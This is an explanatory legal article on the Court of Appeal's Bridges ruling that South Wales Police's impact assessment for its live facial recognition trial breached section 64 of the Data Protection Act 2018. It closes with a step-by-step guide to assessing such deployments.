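# The Bridges ruling on South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for facial recognition

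## The facial recognition trial, the duty to assess it and the court case

*Bridges* is a court case from England and Wales about police use of live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces in real time. South Wales Police began a trial of such a system in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, challenged it in court. He lost in 2019 before the Divisional Court, a two-judge sitting of the High Court, but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). On one of those three grounds, the judges held that the force had not properly assessed the trial's risks to people's rights in its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written assessment that a police force must make before it begins high-risk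 processing of personal data.

### How AFR Locate worked

South Wales Police called its system AFR Locate, after "automated facial recognition", the judges' term for the technology. It ran on NEC's NeoFace Watch software, and the Home Office helped pay for the trial. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the Divisional Court judgment by Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), gives the fullest account of how the system worked, and nobody disputed that account on appeal.

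Before each deployment, officers compiled a watchlist of facial images to load into the system, mostly photographs the force had taken of people in custody. The software measured the features of each face and recorded them as a set of numbers called a biometric template. Officers then set up cameras on a van or a pole. As people walked into view, the software detected the faces in the live footage, made a template of each one and compared it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and a higher score meant the two images were more likely to show the same person.

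Someone has to set the score at which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more people who merely resemble someone on the list. Manufacturers generally suggest a value, commonly one that limits false alerts to 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, but most systems let the user change it. South Wales Police's operating procedure set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, the system could have produced about 21 false alerts without breaching the ceiling at a rugby international in November 2017, where it scanned about 21,500 faces.

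When the system produced an alert, a police officer acting as the system operator compared the two images. If they seemed to show different people, the operator took no further action. If the operator believed they matched, the operator could tell officers nearby. According to the force, those officers made their own judgement before approaching anyone. They might then ask to speak to the person, or use their powers to search or arrest.

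When the software found no match, it immediately deleted the image of the face and its template, and no officer saw either. The force kept images associated with an alert for up to 24 hours. It kept the ordinary camera footage and a report of each match, including the person's name, for 31 days. It deleted the watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment.

The force deployed AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, including at rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the force wanted to scan as many people as possible. It scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, though Haddon-Cave and Swift pointed out that this is the number of scans, not of people. The force did not routinely record how many people it had scanned.

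The watchlists were much smaller, at 400 to 800 people according to both courts, with a maximum of 2,000 images. The range must be rough, since the three lists for one deployment in December 2017 added up to 919. Nearly everyone whose face the system measured was therefore a passer-by who was not on the watchlist, and the police suspected very few of them of anything.

The lists held people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, crime suspects, missing and vulnerable people, people whose presence at a particular event worried the police, and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. The force could list people suspected of any offence, however minor, and generally did not need a specific reason to expect them at the chosen place. It usually chose places where the cameras would catch the most faces, or events with a history of disorder. This discretion over whom to look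 for and where was later decisive in the appeal.

The force used the system openly. It advertised deployments on social media, displayed large notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards in the street. But an inspector told the Divisional Court that officers sometimes held back details of a deployment so that a wanted person would turn up. The judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many people never knew the system had scanned them.

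### What section 64 requires

Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* governs how police forces and other "competent authorities" process personal data for law enforcement. Section 64, in the same Part, places the duty to assess on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. In this case, the controller was South Wales Police.

The duty arises when the kind of processing that the controller plans is likely to pose a "high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. To decide whether it is, the controller must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The parties in *Bridges* did not fight over that threshold. The controller must also carry out the assessment before the processing starts, so a force that writes one after its cameras have begun to scan has already missed the deadline, however good the document. Under subsection (3) the assessment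 must include:

- (a) a general description of the processing that the controller plans;
- (b) an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, meaning the people whose data the controller will process;
- (c) the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks;
- (d) the safeguards, security measures and mechanisms that will protect the data and demonstrate compliance with Part 3, taking into account the rights and legitimate interests of data subjects and of anyone else concerned.

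Subsection (2) defines the assessment rather narrowly, as covering the impact "on the protection of personal data". Item (b) is wider, so a force could store its data perfectly and still fail on (b) if it misjudged how the processing affects a right such as the right to private life.

Section 65 requires a force planning a new filing system to consult the Information Commissioner first if its assessment shows a high risk without measures to reduce it. If the Commissioner thinks the plan would break Part 3, the Commissioner must give written advice within six weeks, or a month more for complex cases. Section 35 restricts "sensitive processing", which includes using biometric data to identify individuals uniquely. Without consent, a force may carry out sensitive processing only if it is strictly necessary, meets a condition in Schedule 8 to the Act, and is covered by an "appropriate policy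 document". South Wales Police argued that AFR Locate involved sensitive processing only of people on the watchlist. Haddon-Cave and Swift disagreed because the software cannot compare a passer-by with the list without first making a template that singles out the passer-by too.

Parliament amended much of Part 3 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but it did not change section 64. The wording in force in May 2026 is identical to that of the *Data Protection Act 2018* as it stood on 25 May 2018, the day the section took effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, mentions no change to impact assessments in its guidance for law enforcement bodies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), which it updated in June 2026 once all the data protection provisions were in force.

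### Article 8 in order

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it binding on UK public bodies. Courts apply it in stages. A measure engages Article 8 if it concerns private life at all, and interferes with the right if it intrudes on private life. It infringes the right only if the public body cannot justify the intrusion under Article 8(2), which requires the intrusion to be "in accordance with the law" and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime.

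Suppose a police force keeps the fingerprints of everyone it arrests. Fingerprints identify a person uniquely, so the practice engages Article 8, and keeping them without consent interferes with the right. The interference may still be lawful. A court first looks for accessible rules on whose prints officers may keep and for how long. If every police station decides for itself, the practice is not in accordance with the law and the force has infringed Article 8, even if the prints help to solve murders. If the rules are clear enough, the court considers whether the practice is proportionate. It asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the practice serves it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the practice strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. If the practice is disproportionate, the force has infringed Article 8 even though its rules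 are clear.

South Wales Police tried to stop the sequence at the start. People in a public street expect cameras, it argued, and the software discarded a passer-by's data almost instantly, without any human seeing it. Haddon-Cave and Swift rejected this. A face is visible to everyone, but so are the ridges on a fingertip, and in both cases the measurements identify one person precisely. Capturing them even momentarily was enough. (Readers of that judgment should know that its authors sometimes write "infringement" where they mean interference. They held that AFR Locate did "entail infringement" of Article 8(1) rights and then found it justified.)

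The Court of Appeal added that the question of law has a yes-or-no answer, and that calling a deployment a trial does not change it. If the answer is no, a court does not need to consider proportionality.

### The claim and its outcome

Bridges brought his claim against the Chief Constable of South Wales Police with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing nationally, took part as an interested party. The Information Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner intervened in both courts, and the Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales sent written submissions on the appeal. The Information Commissioner agreed with Bridges that the law did not regulate AFR Locate tightly enough.

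Bridges complained about the continuing use of the system and about its use on two days. On 21 December 2017 he was on Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, and on 27 March 2018 he joined a protest outside a defence exhibition at the city's Motorpoint Arena. At the exhibition the system correctly identified one woman, who had made a false bomb report at the same event a year earlier, and the police made no arrests. Nobody could check whether the system had scanned Bridges, because the footage no longer existed. The force accepted for practical reasons that the cameras had recorded him, so the judges could consider the legal questions.

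| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | South Wales Police begins to deploy AFR Locate |
| 21 December 2017 | Queen Street deployment |
| 12 February 2018 | Date of version 4 of the force's privacy impact assessment |
| 27 March 2018 | Motorpoint Arena deployment |
| 25 May 2018 | Section 64 takes effect |
| 3 October 2018 | Bridges files his claim |
| 11 October 2018 | Date of version 5.4 of the force's impact assessment |
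| 4 September 2019 | The Divisional Court dismisses the claim |
| 11 August 2020 | The Court of Appeal allows the appeal on three of five grounds |

Both deployments took place before section 64 came into force. The parties asked the Divisional Court to treat them as if they had happened afterwards, and it did, but the section 64 dispute was mainly about the October 2018 impact assessment and the force's continuing use of the system. The Court of Appeal tied its formal finding on section 64 to that "ongoing use". Bridges also complained that the force had no impact assessment on the day the section took effect. Haddon-Cave and Swift rejected this complaint because they were satisfied that the force's earlier privacy impact assessment, which it had revised and retitled, covered the gap.

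The appeal judges decided the five grounds unanimously:

1. Ground 1 succeeded, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy, so the interference with Article 8 was not in accordance with the law.
2. Ground 2 failed, because the Divisional Court had made no error in finding the two deployments proportionate, given how slight their effect on Bridges was.
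3. Ground 3 succeeded, because the force had written its impact assessment on the footing that it was not infringing Article 8, and so had not met section 64(3)(b) and (c).
4. Ground 4 failed, because the Divisional Court was entitled to leave open whether the force's policy document on sensitive processing was good enough.
5. Ground 5 succeeded, because the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

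On ground 5, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, though the judges had no clear evidence that it was. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires a public authority to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, which includes making reasonable enquiries about what it does not yet know. The force relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. In his figures, 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men, though many of the false alerts for women involved two faces with unusually generic features. The court found a more basic problem with his review, which was that he knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past without setting one off. Without data on the second group, it is impossible to work out whether the software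 errs more often for some people than for others. NEC declined to release details of the software's training data for commercial reasons. The judges thought that understandable, but it did not relieve the force of its own duty to check.

Bridges got a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on these three points, in wording the force had proposed. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), South Wales Police did not seek to appeal.

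## Why the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient

Bridges complained that South Wales Police had written version 5.4 of the impact assessment without treating the scanning of passers-by as sensitive processing of their data, or recognising that it interferes with their Article 8 rights. Haddon-Cave and Swift agreed with him on both points of law but still found the assessment adequate, because of how they thought a court should review such a document.

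### The Divisional Court's test

The judges compared section 64 with the equality duty. Both require a public body to think about possible harm before it acts, and to use its judgement about how to prevent it. The controller must comply with section 64, and a reasonable attempt that falls short is not enough. But because any assessment involves judgement, a court will not necessarily replace the controller's view with its own on every matter. A controller breaches the duty if it bases its assessment on a "demonstrably false" footing, or if its work is "clearly lacking". If it has assessed the risks conscientiously, a court that second-guesses it will "overstep the mark". The judges drew on an equality case in which Lord Justice Underhill said that inessential errors cannot prove a breach. They said that the Information Commissioner should take the same approach when enforcing section 64,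 and that a court should give weight to the Commissioner's guidance without treating it as a substitute for the Act.

The assessment met this standard. The force had explained the processing clearly, mentioned concerns about the public's privacy, considered whether it might breach Article 8, and set out how long it would keep passers-by's data and why. The judges added that section 64 does not require a controller to identify the legal risks of its plans, so in their view the force had done more than it needed to.

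The Divisional Court had just rejected the force's view of the law on passers-by, but it did not ask whether that view had shaped the impact assessment. Bridges's lawyers based this part of the appeal on that omission.

### Which criticisms the appeal judges rejected or left undecided

In the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, the written outline of Bridges's case, Squires, Wills and Goulding (2020) accepted the Divisional Court's test but used it to challenge the court's conclusion. They quoted the test with approval, stopping just before the sentence about conscientious assessment. The force had argued throughout the case that Article 8 was not engaged for passers-by and that it did not process their personal data. They wrote that the assessment "unsurprisingly" reflected the same mistakes, and so rested on a demonstrably false basis. Dan Squires said no more about this at the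 hearing, but Gerry Facenna, the Information Commissioner's barrister, did, and he raised more complaints about the assessment.

The ground of appeal alleged only two errors of law, one about whether Article 8 was engaged and one about the biometric data of passers-by. The Court of Appeal held both lawyers to that wording, so it did not address several serious criticisms of the assessment.

| Criticism of the assessment | Who made it | What the judges did with it |
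|---|---|---|
| The force did not recognise that it processed passers-by's data | Bridges | Replied that the document made it obvious that the cameras would catch large numbers of the public |
| The force did not acknowledge that passers-by's Article 8 rights were engaged | Bridges | Found that it had discussed Article 8, but had wrongly assumed there was no infringement |
| The force barely considered the indiscriminate scale of the collection | ICO | Gave no separate answer, but noted that the force had stated its aim of scanning as many people as possible |
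| The force did little to assess privacy risks or ways to reduce them | ICO | Credited it with an attempt, but found section 64(3)(b) and (c) unmet |
| The force ignored the rights to protest and to free speech | Bridges | Left undecided, as outside the ground |
| The force did not properly address the effects of false matches, such as longer retention and more intrusive police action | ICO | Left undecided, as outside the ground |
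| The force ignored possible bias by race and sex | ICO | Left undecided here, though the judges considered bias under the equality duty |

The judges thought some of the criticisms unfair. The force had acknowledged that people might see the technology as intrusive and that Article 8 was relevant. It had explained that the system would breach Article 8 unless its use was in accordance with the law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate. It had concluded that AFR Locate would meet these conditions if officers used it as described.

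The judges in *Bridges* did not decide whether an impact assessment must cover protest rights, false matches or bias, so a police force cannot cite the case as authority for leaving them out. The words "rights and freedoms" in section 64(3)(b) look wide enough to cover all three.

### The reasoning that decided the ground

The decisive reasoning takes up only two paragraphs of the judgment. It begins with the force's premise that, in the judges' words, Article 8 "is not engaged or, more accurately, is not infringed". Bridges had complained that the force thought Article 8 was not engaged. The judges' correction matters because the force could have answered that complaint by writing that scanning passers-by engages Article 8 and interferes with it, but that the interference is justified, and the assessment would still have failed on the judges' reasoning.

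The court then relied on its findings under Ground 1, where it had held that the interference was not justified. Both sides accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the rules behind it must be. The judges considered live facial recognition less intrusive than keeping people's fingerprints and DNA, but more intrusive than keeping notes on what they do in public. It was new and automated, used sensitive data, and processed the faces of a great many people in whom the police had no interest. The rules therefore had to give officers more guidance, but they required little more than that officers act for a proper policing purpose and only where necessary.

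Jason Beer, the force's barrister, took the judges through its documents to look for tighter limits. The watchlist categories in the force's earlier privacy impact assessment included people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective. An outsider could check, for example, whether a court has issued a warrant for someone. But the intelligence category could cover anyone who interested the police, so in practice it left the choice to the individual officer.

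The October 2018 assessment did not mention the intelligence category. The force gave the system's purpose as finding suspects wanted by the courts and police, people who might pose a risk to themselves and others, and people who might be vulnerable. The judges said that this did not help the force. They did not explain why, but the force's watchlists had included people of possible interest for intelligence purposes, so the assessment described a narrower system than the one officers were using and gave readers no reason to consider what might happen to a person listed on an officer's hunch.

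The force's operating procedure was not much better, because it did not specify which adults could be on a watchlist. The factors for officers to consider were the size of the watchlist, the quality and source of each image, and the reason for including it. Children would not ordinarily appear.

Beer, counsel for the force, could point to almost nothing that limited where the cameras could go. The force had written in the assessment that it had used the system at "all event types", from big concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this described past deployments without limiting future ones. The operating procedure left the decision to a senior officer wherever possible, but that officer had no criteria for making it.

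Finally, the court connected these gaps to section 64. Because the force believed that its rules were good enough, it had not properly assessed the risks created by their vagueness, which paragraph (b) requires, or set out measures against those risks, which paragraph (c) requires. The judges called this the "inevitable consequence" of their findings under Ground 1, despite the force's attempt to deal with Article 8. Facenna had suggested the same link at the hearing, when he said that the Divisional Court's ruling on section 64 had to be seen in the context of its ruling on Article 8.

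Squires, Wills and Goulding had illustrated this kind of risk with the example of a member of a peaceful protest movement whom nobody suspects of a crime. She could not tell whether the police were allowed to put her on a watchlist to gather intelligence. Nor could she find out whether they had, since the police usually neither confirm nor deny such things. The force could have considered how likely this was and how it would prevent it, without first deciding whether Article 8 forbade it.

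### Why proportionality did not rescue the document

The same judges found the use of AFR Locate proportionate. This may seem inconsistent with finding the assessment deficient, since it is unclear what the force had failed to assess if the harm was slight.

Part of the reason is that an interference without adequate rules infringes Article 8 even if it is proportionate. The force's premise was therefore wrong whatever the judges decided about proportionality (Ground 2), which they considered only because they had heard full argument on it.

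The proportionality finding was also limited to two days in Cardiff and their effect on Bridges, whom no officer stopped and who was not on a watchlist. Squires argued that the judges should add up the effects on everyone whose face the system had scanned, which he put at about 12,000 people in an average deployment. They refused, reasoning that a negligible effect does not become more serious because many people experience it. But they accepted that a court might consider everyone affected if the challenge was to a general measure, such as a policy. An impact assessment seems closer to a general measure than to a single deployment, since the force wrote it to cover all of them. The people most exposed to officers' discretion over watchlists are those placed on them, and the court did not consider their position under Ground 2.

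### A strict reading and a narrow one

On a strict reading of the judgment, an impact assessment fails automatically if the controller concludes that it will not infringe Article 8 and a court later disagrees. On a narrow reading, that mistake matters only if it led the controller to leave real risks unexamined.

The Court of Appeal's press summary suggests the strict reading. Its one-sentence explanation for the finding is that the force wrote the assessment on the basis that Article 8 was not infringed. Mitchell (2020) took a similar view in *R (Edward Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, a barrister's note on the case, writing that Ground 1 was "determinative" of the section 64 challenge and that the defect "necessarily followed".

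The two readings give different answers when a controller's only mistake is how it weighs the benefits against the intrusion. For example, a force with clear, published rules might estimate how many people it will scan, consider what a false match does to someone, plan measures against each risk, and conclude that the benefits justify the intrusion. If a court later disagrees, the force has breached both section 64 and Article 8 on the strict reading, but only Article 8 on the narrow reading, because it assessed every risk.

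The narrow reading, that the legal error was not enough by itself to make the assessment deficient, seems better. If the error had been enough, the judges could have stopped after identifying it. They went on to say what the force had failed to do as a result, and tied that failure to the two paragraphs of section 64(3) that deal with risks and measures. They also did not disagree with the Divisional Court's remark that section 64 does not require a controller to identify legal risks. However, they described the failure as an "inevitable" result of the error, which is a strong word, and did not discuss whether an assessment could ever be wrong about Article 8 and still be adequate.

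In a case like *Bridges*, it makes little practical difference whether the assessment is deficient because of the legal mistake or because of the missing analysis. The two nearly always occur together, because a force that wrongly thinks its rules are clear has no reason to plan for the harm that unclear rules might do. The distinction matters much more for mistakes about proportionality, but the judges had no such mistake before them.

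In *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* (2020), a post on the information law blog Panopticon, Robin Hopkins also read the ruling narrowly. He thought the assessment was deficient "only in that" the force had missed the problem with the rules, and that it otherwise "passed muster". The first claim is right, but the second goes too far because the judges expressly left several criticisms undecided.

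### What became of the Divisional Court's test

The appeal judges quoted the "demonstrably false" test only when summarising Bridges's argument. They neither approved nor rejected it, and they did not use its language in their own conclusion.

The Court of Appeal could be said to have applied the test without saying so. The force assumed that its use of facial recognition would not infringe Article 8, which was false. But it is hard to call that assumption *demonstrably* false in October 2018, because two senior judges accepted the same conclusion eleven months later. The other half of the test fits better, since an assessment that omits the risks of an open-ended watchlist is arguably "clearly lacking", even if its author was honest.

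It seems more likely that the Court of Appeal did not need the Divisional Court's test, under which courts respect a controller's judgement on matters of evaluation, such as how serious a risk is or which safeguard would work best. Whether an interference is in accordance with the law is a question with one right answer, and courts decide it without deferring to the police. Once the judges had answered it, they treated the deficiency in the assessment as following automatically. The test may therefore survive for ordinary disputes about evaluation, though any lawyer who relies on it must acknowledge that it comes from a decision the Court of Appeal overturned on this ground.

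A breach of section 64 does not depend on carelessness. The Divisional Court had said that a reasonable attempt is not enough, and the appeal judges found the assessment deficient while giving the force credit for trying. This is somewhat hard on the assessment's author. Mitchell pointed out that the two courts had reached opposite answers on the same facts, and he called the exercise "essentially subjective". If judges disagree, a police officer or data protection manager can hardly be called careless for choosing the losing side. But the author could fairly easily have noticed, without predicting a court ruling, that no document specified who could not be put on a watchlist.

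### Should an author assume that the right is infringed?

The law firm Gowling WLG drew a more cautious lesson in its briefing *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020), which advised that an impact assessment should assume the right to privacy is engaged and "likely to be infringed".

The advice is right that scanning a passer-by engages Article 8, as both courts held. But the judges did not say that infringement is likely. They found a fault in one force's rules that better rules could cure, and Bridges himself accepted that the police could use the technology lawfully. A public body must not infringe Article 8, so if it took the advice literally and concluded that it probably would, it should change or drop its plan. The firm may have meant "interfered with", which would be correct. An author can safely assume an interference but must then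 test whether it is justified.

A later case makes a general presumption of infringement harder to defend. In 2024 two claimants challenged the Metropolitan Police's new policy on live facial recognition, which limits the purposes, people and places for which officers may use it. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, explained that breadth alone does not make a discretion unlawful. The rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, such as those based on an official's whim or malice. The High Court dismissed the challenge and found the policy compatible with Article 8 and with the rights to free speech and assembly (Local Government Lawyer, 2026). The ruling shows that a force can use this technology without infringing Article 8, although the claim was not about section 64.

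Holgate and Farbey wrote in that judgment that the Court of Appeal had agreed that there was no violation of Bridges's Article 8 rights. This could mislead readers of *Bridges*, because if it were literally true, the force's premise would have been correct and the finding on its impact assessment would have no basis. They were probably referring only to proportionality, because elsewhere they accept that a measure without sufficiently foreseeable rules violates whichever right it engages.

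### What the court ordered

In its *Order* (2020), the Court of Appeal formally declared that the force's use of the technology, on the two days and on an ongoing basis, was not in accordance with the law. It then declared that, "as a consequence", the force's impact assessment "did not comply with section 64(3)(b) and (c)" of the Act in respect of its ongoing use of the technology.

The force had proposed this wording, presumably because it attributes the failure to the Article 8 problem and contains no other criticism of the assessment. The judges preferred it to Bridges's version because they thought it reflected their judgment more accurately.

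The judges did not order the force to stop using AFR Locate, quash the assessment, set a deadline for a new one or award damages. Each side paid its own costs, as agreed. The judges also did not answer Bridges's argument, written by Squires, Wills and Goulding, that a lawful impact assessment is a "condition precedent" to lawful processing, which would make every scan unlawful until the force had a valid assessment. The point made little difference in this case because the scanning was already unlawful under Ground 1, but it would matter a great deal to a force that had good rules and a deficient assessment.

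## How to assess live facial recognition before using it

Section 64 lists what an impact assessment must contain but sets no order for the work. The steps below cover the legal questions before the risks because South Wales Police assumed its rules were good enough and so never looked for the risks those rules created.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the processing | Section 64(3)(a) |
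| 2. Count everyone affected, including passers-by | Implied by section 64(3)(b) and (4) |
| 3. Treat passers-by's face data as sensitive | Section 35, as the Divisional Court read it |
| 4. Identify the legal basis and test the rules on who and where | Section 35(2) and the Court of Appeal's ruling |
| 5. Judge necessity and proportionality | Article 8(2) and section 35(5) |
| 6. List the risks to each right | Section 64(3)(b) |
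| 7. Match each risk to a measure | Section 64(3)(c) and (d) |
| 8. Consult the ICO if a high risk remains | Section 65 |
| 9. Sign off | Police practice |
| 10. Review | Guidance and police practice |

As an example, suppose South Wales Police wanted to repeat its Queen Street deployment of 21 December 2017 and wrote the assessment in October 2018, when it knew how most of the trial had gone.

### Describing the system and counting the people

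A force should start its assessment before it signs a contract. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments*, guidance for law enforcement bodies that has been under review since the 2025 Act, gives the example of a police force that assesses a surveillance drone before buying it. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) lists an intended start date of December 2025, but the project team submitted the form to the force's information managers on 10 February 2026. If the force had kept to its planned start, it would have scanned faces for weeks before finishing the assessment.

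Whoever writes the assessment must decide whether to write one for the whole programme or one for each deployment. An early version of the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, from about the start of 2020, combines the two. It is a general assessment that officers must review before each deployment and amend to fit the watchlist and the place. This saves work, but it protects nobody if officers adopt the general text without reading it.

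For Queen Street, the description would cover one marked van, operating live from 8 am to 4 pm in a busy shopping area, with three watchlists: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects. An inspector told Haddon-Cave and Swift that the main purpose was to find "Priority and Prolific Offenders", but the third list included, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. Either the purpose was wider than the inspector said or the list was too long, and the assessment's author should settle which before going on. An assessment can easily describe the system managers have in mind instead of the one officers use, as the force's did when it left out the intelligence category.

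The force knew exactly how many people were on its lists but not how many walked past the cameras. The trial's totals give an average of roughly 10,000 faces per deployment, though the crowd at Queen Street, four days before Christmas, may well have been larger. At that average, the system would have scanned about eleven faces for every person on the lists.

Whoever writes the assessment must also choose how to express errors. The system produced ten possible matches that day, of which two were false, and the eight true matches led to two arrests. If it scanned 10,000 faces, the trial average, the false alert rate was one in 5,000 faces, within the force's ceiling of one in 1,000. But one in five alerts was false, which is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Over the longer period from June 2017 to June 2018, 208 of 290 alerts (72%) were false. An assessment that gave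 only the rate per face, or only the Queen Street figures, would have made the system look far more reliable than it was.

Those rates are now out of date. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts, none of them false, from about 61,000 faces in four deployments between 6 and 8 January. Each watchlist had more than 16,800 entries, about 18 times as many as in Cardiff. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that it had gone several years without a false alert. An assessment written today should use recent results from the same software at the same threshold as the planned deployment.

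### Passers-by's face data

An assessment has to treat a passer-by's facial measurements as personal data. Haddon-Cave and Swift accepted that they are personal data because they single one person out from everyone else, whether or not anyone knows the person's name. The judges also considered whether the force could combine the measurements with other information to work out who the person was, but thought this speculative.

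The same judges held that the scan is sensitive processing of passers-by's data too. The force's argument against this relied on section 35 referring to identifying "an individual", and the force accepted that it would have lost if the Act had said "the individual". The Court of Appeal noted that everyone involved accepted by the time of the appeal that the data were sensitive.

Section 35 applies to scans of passers-by even if the software deletes their templates at once, so the force must meet that section's conditions for them too. The assessment should list deletion among its measures as a safeguard. For the Schedule 8 condition, South Wales Police relied on its common law duty to prevent and detect crime, together with a substantial public interest. A force cannot rely on consent instead when it scans a crowded street.

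The force also needs a policy document that covers this processing. South Wales Police's November 2018 document did not appear to deal with members of the public, which was one reason the Divisional Court doubted that it was adequate.

### Who can go on the list and where the cameras can go

A police force needs both a legal power to use live facial recognition and rules that limit its use. In its early assessment, the Metropolitan Police quoted the Divisional Court's view that the police's common law powers were "amply sufficient". Some months later, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's rules inadequate, even though the force had the power to use the technology.

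A police force can test its rules by giving them to someone outside the project, along with a draft watchlist and the reason for each entry, and asking who should come off. For the Queen Street lists, that person could check the 382 warrants against court records. The 536 suspects would also pass, because the appeal judges accepted suspicion of an offence as an objective category, though that doesn't settle whether so long a list was proportionate. Nobody could apply the test to the category "other persons where intelligence is required".

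The judges suggested a rule that police use the technology only where officers have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be present. The suspects came from the whole force area, which stretches west beyond Swansea, so the assessment's author would have to explain why officers expected them in the centre of Cardiff. Anyone without a plausible connection to the location should come off the list. The judges also wanted local policies to be public, and hoped that forces would require the immediate deletion of unmatched data rather than just describe it.

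The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has since written national guidance. In the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), it limits lists to:

- people wanted by the courts;
- people suspected of an offence, or reasonably suspected of being about to commit one;
- people who would breach bail conditions or a court order by being at the location;
- missing people at increased risk of harm;
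- people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others;
- victims, likely witnesses and close associates of certain wanted or dangerous people, by exception and with written reasons.

Officers must review the list before each deployment and load it no more than 24 hours ahead. "Risk of harm" is still a wide category, since it includes financial harm and possible threats to national security, but the officer who authorises the deployment must see intelligence about the particular person.

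The College of Policing is less definite about places. Its *Where* (2022) lists sites where people may expect more privacy or feel less able to speak freely, including hospitals, places of worship, schools, polling stations and demonstrations. It does not rule any of them out, but the authorising officer must ask whether the deployment needs to be there and whether the police could achieve the same aim elsewhere.

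The Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy restricts deployments to permitted locations, including "crime hotspots". According to Computer Weekly, the claimants in the 2026 challenge argued that these hotspots cover vast areas of London and that the force used the same watchlists in different hotspots on the same day. They also objected to the force's definition of "serious crime" as any offence that could lead to a year or more in prison. The force's records give some support to the complaint about watchlists. The four lists from January 2026, used in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, differed in size by at most 12 entries, so they were probably almost the same list. The Court of Appeal had expected the choice of people on a watchlist to guide where the police deploy, and that connection looks weak here.

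Holgate and Farbey nevertheless found the policy lawful. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports that an appeal against their judgment is planned, so an author who copies the London rules should follow the appeal.

South Wales Police also changed its policies after *Bridges*, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. For a later operation in Cardiff, the force said it was looking for suspects, wanted people and high-risk missing people in marked recognition zones (Digital Watch's *Live facial recognition rolled out in Cardiff policing operation*). That list has no intelligence category, but only the underlying policy can show whether officers must keep to the list.

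### Necessity and proportionality

Haddon-Cave and Swift quoted a group of European data protection regulators who said that strict necessity calls for "precise and particularly solid justifications". Whoever writes the assessment therefore has to choose a fair comparison. The Metropolitan Police correctly argued in its early assessment that no officer can remember every face on a watchlist or easily pick someone out of a large crowd, but this compares the software only with an officer standing in the same street. For the 382 people wanted on warrants, the obvious alternative was to visit their last known addresses, and the writer would need to say how often that had failed.

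The Court of Appeal accepted that a force may count the benefits it expects as well as past results. On Queen Street, police scanned perhaps 10,000 faces and made two arrests. No formula can determine whether that is enough. But a force that records which watchlist led to each arrest can at least find out whether a list of 536 suspects leads to any arrests beyond those from the list of warrants.

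Surveys can help to show what the public expects of live facial recognition, but they cannot show that a less intrusive method would fail. The Metropolitan Police cited a 2019 survey for the ICO in which 82% of people found police use of the technology acceptable, and 58% would accept being stopped because of a false match.

The courts found the Queen Street deployment proportionate partly because it was open, lasted a limited time and covered a small area. Police forces should be careful about relying on that conclusion when they assess other deployments. The Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and a force that scans the same streets indefinitely cannot argue that its use is limited in time.

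### Listing risks and choosing measures

The appeal judges did not decide whether an assessment must deal with protest, false matches and bias. It is safest to cover all three, and to consider separately the people on the watchlist, the people who walk past the cameras and the people who stay away because of them.

The following entries are illustrative and do not come from any force's assessment. In October 2018, South Wales Police left out the analysis in the middle column.

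| | Listing on a hunch | False match |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An officer lists a regular protester whom nobody suspects of a crime. Police stop her, and she gives up protesting. | The software mistakes a passer-by for someone on the list, and officers stop or search him. |
| People affected | Anyone whose photograph the force holds | Any of about 10,000 people scanned (trial average), especially those the software recognises less well |
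| Evidence | Past lists included people "of possible interest", and no rule excludes any adult. | 2 of 10 alerts on Queen Street were false, as were 208 of 290 over about a year. |
| Measures | List only people wanted on a warrant or suspected of a named offence. An officer outside the operation checks each reason and removes anyone not expected in central Cardiff. | The operator and the officer in the street compare the images separately. Nobody makes an arrest on an alert alone. The force tests accuracy by race, sex and age before use. |
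| Remaining risk | Low, if the outside officer really does remove names | Medium, because people also misidentify faces |

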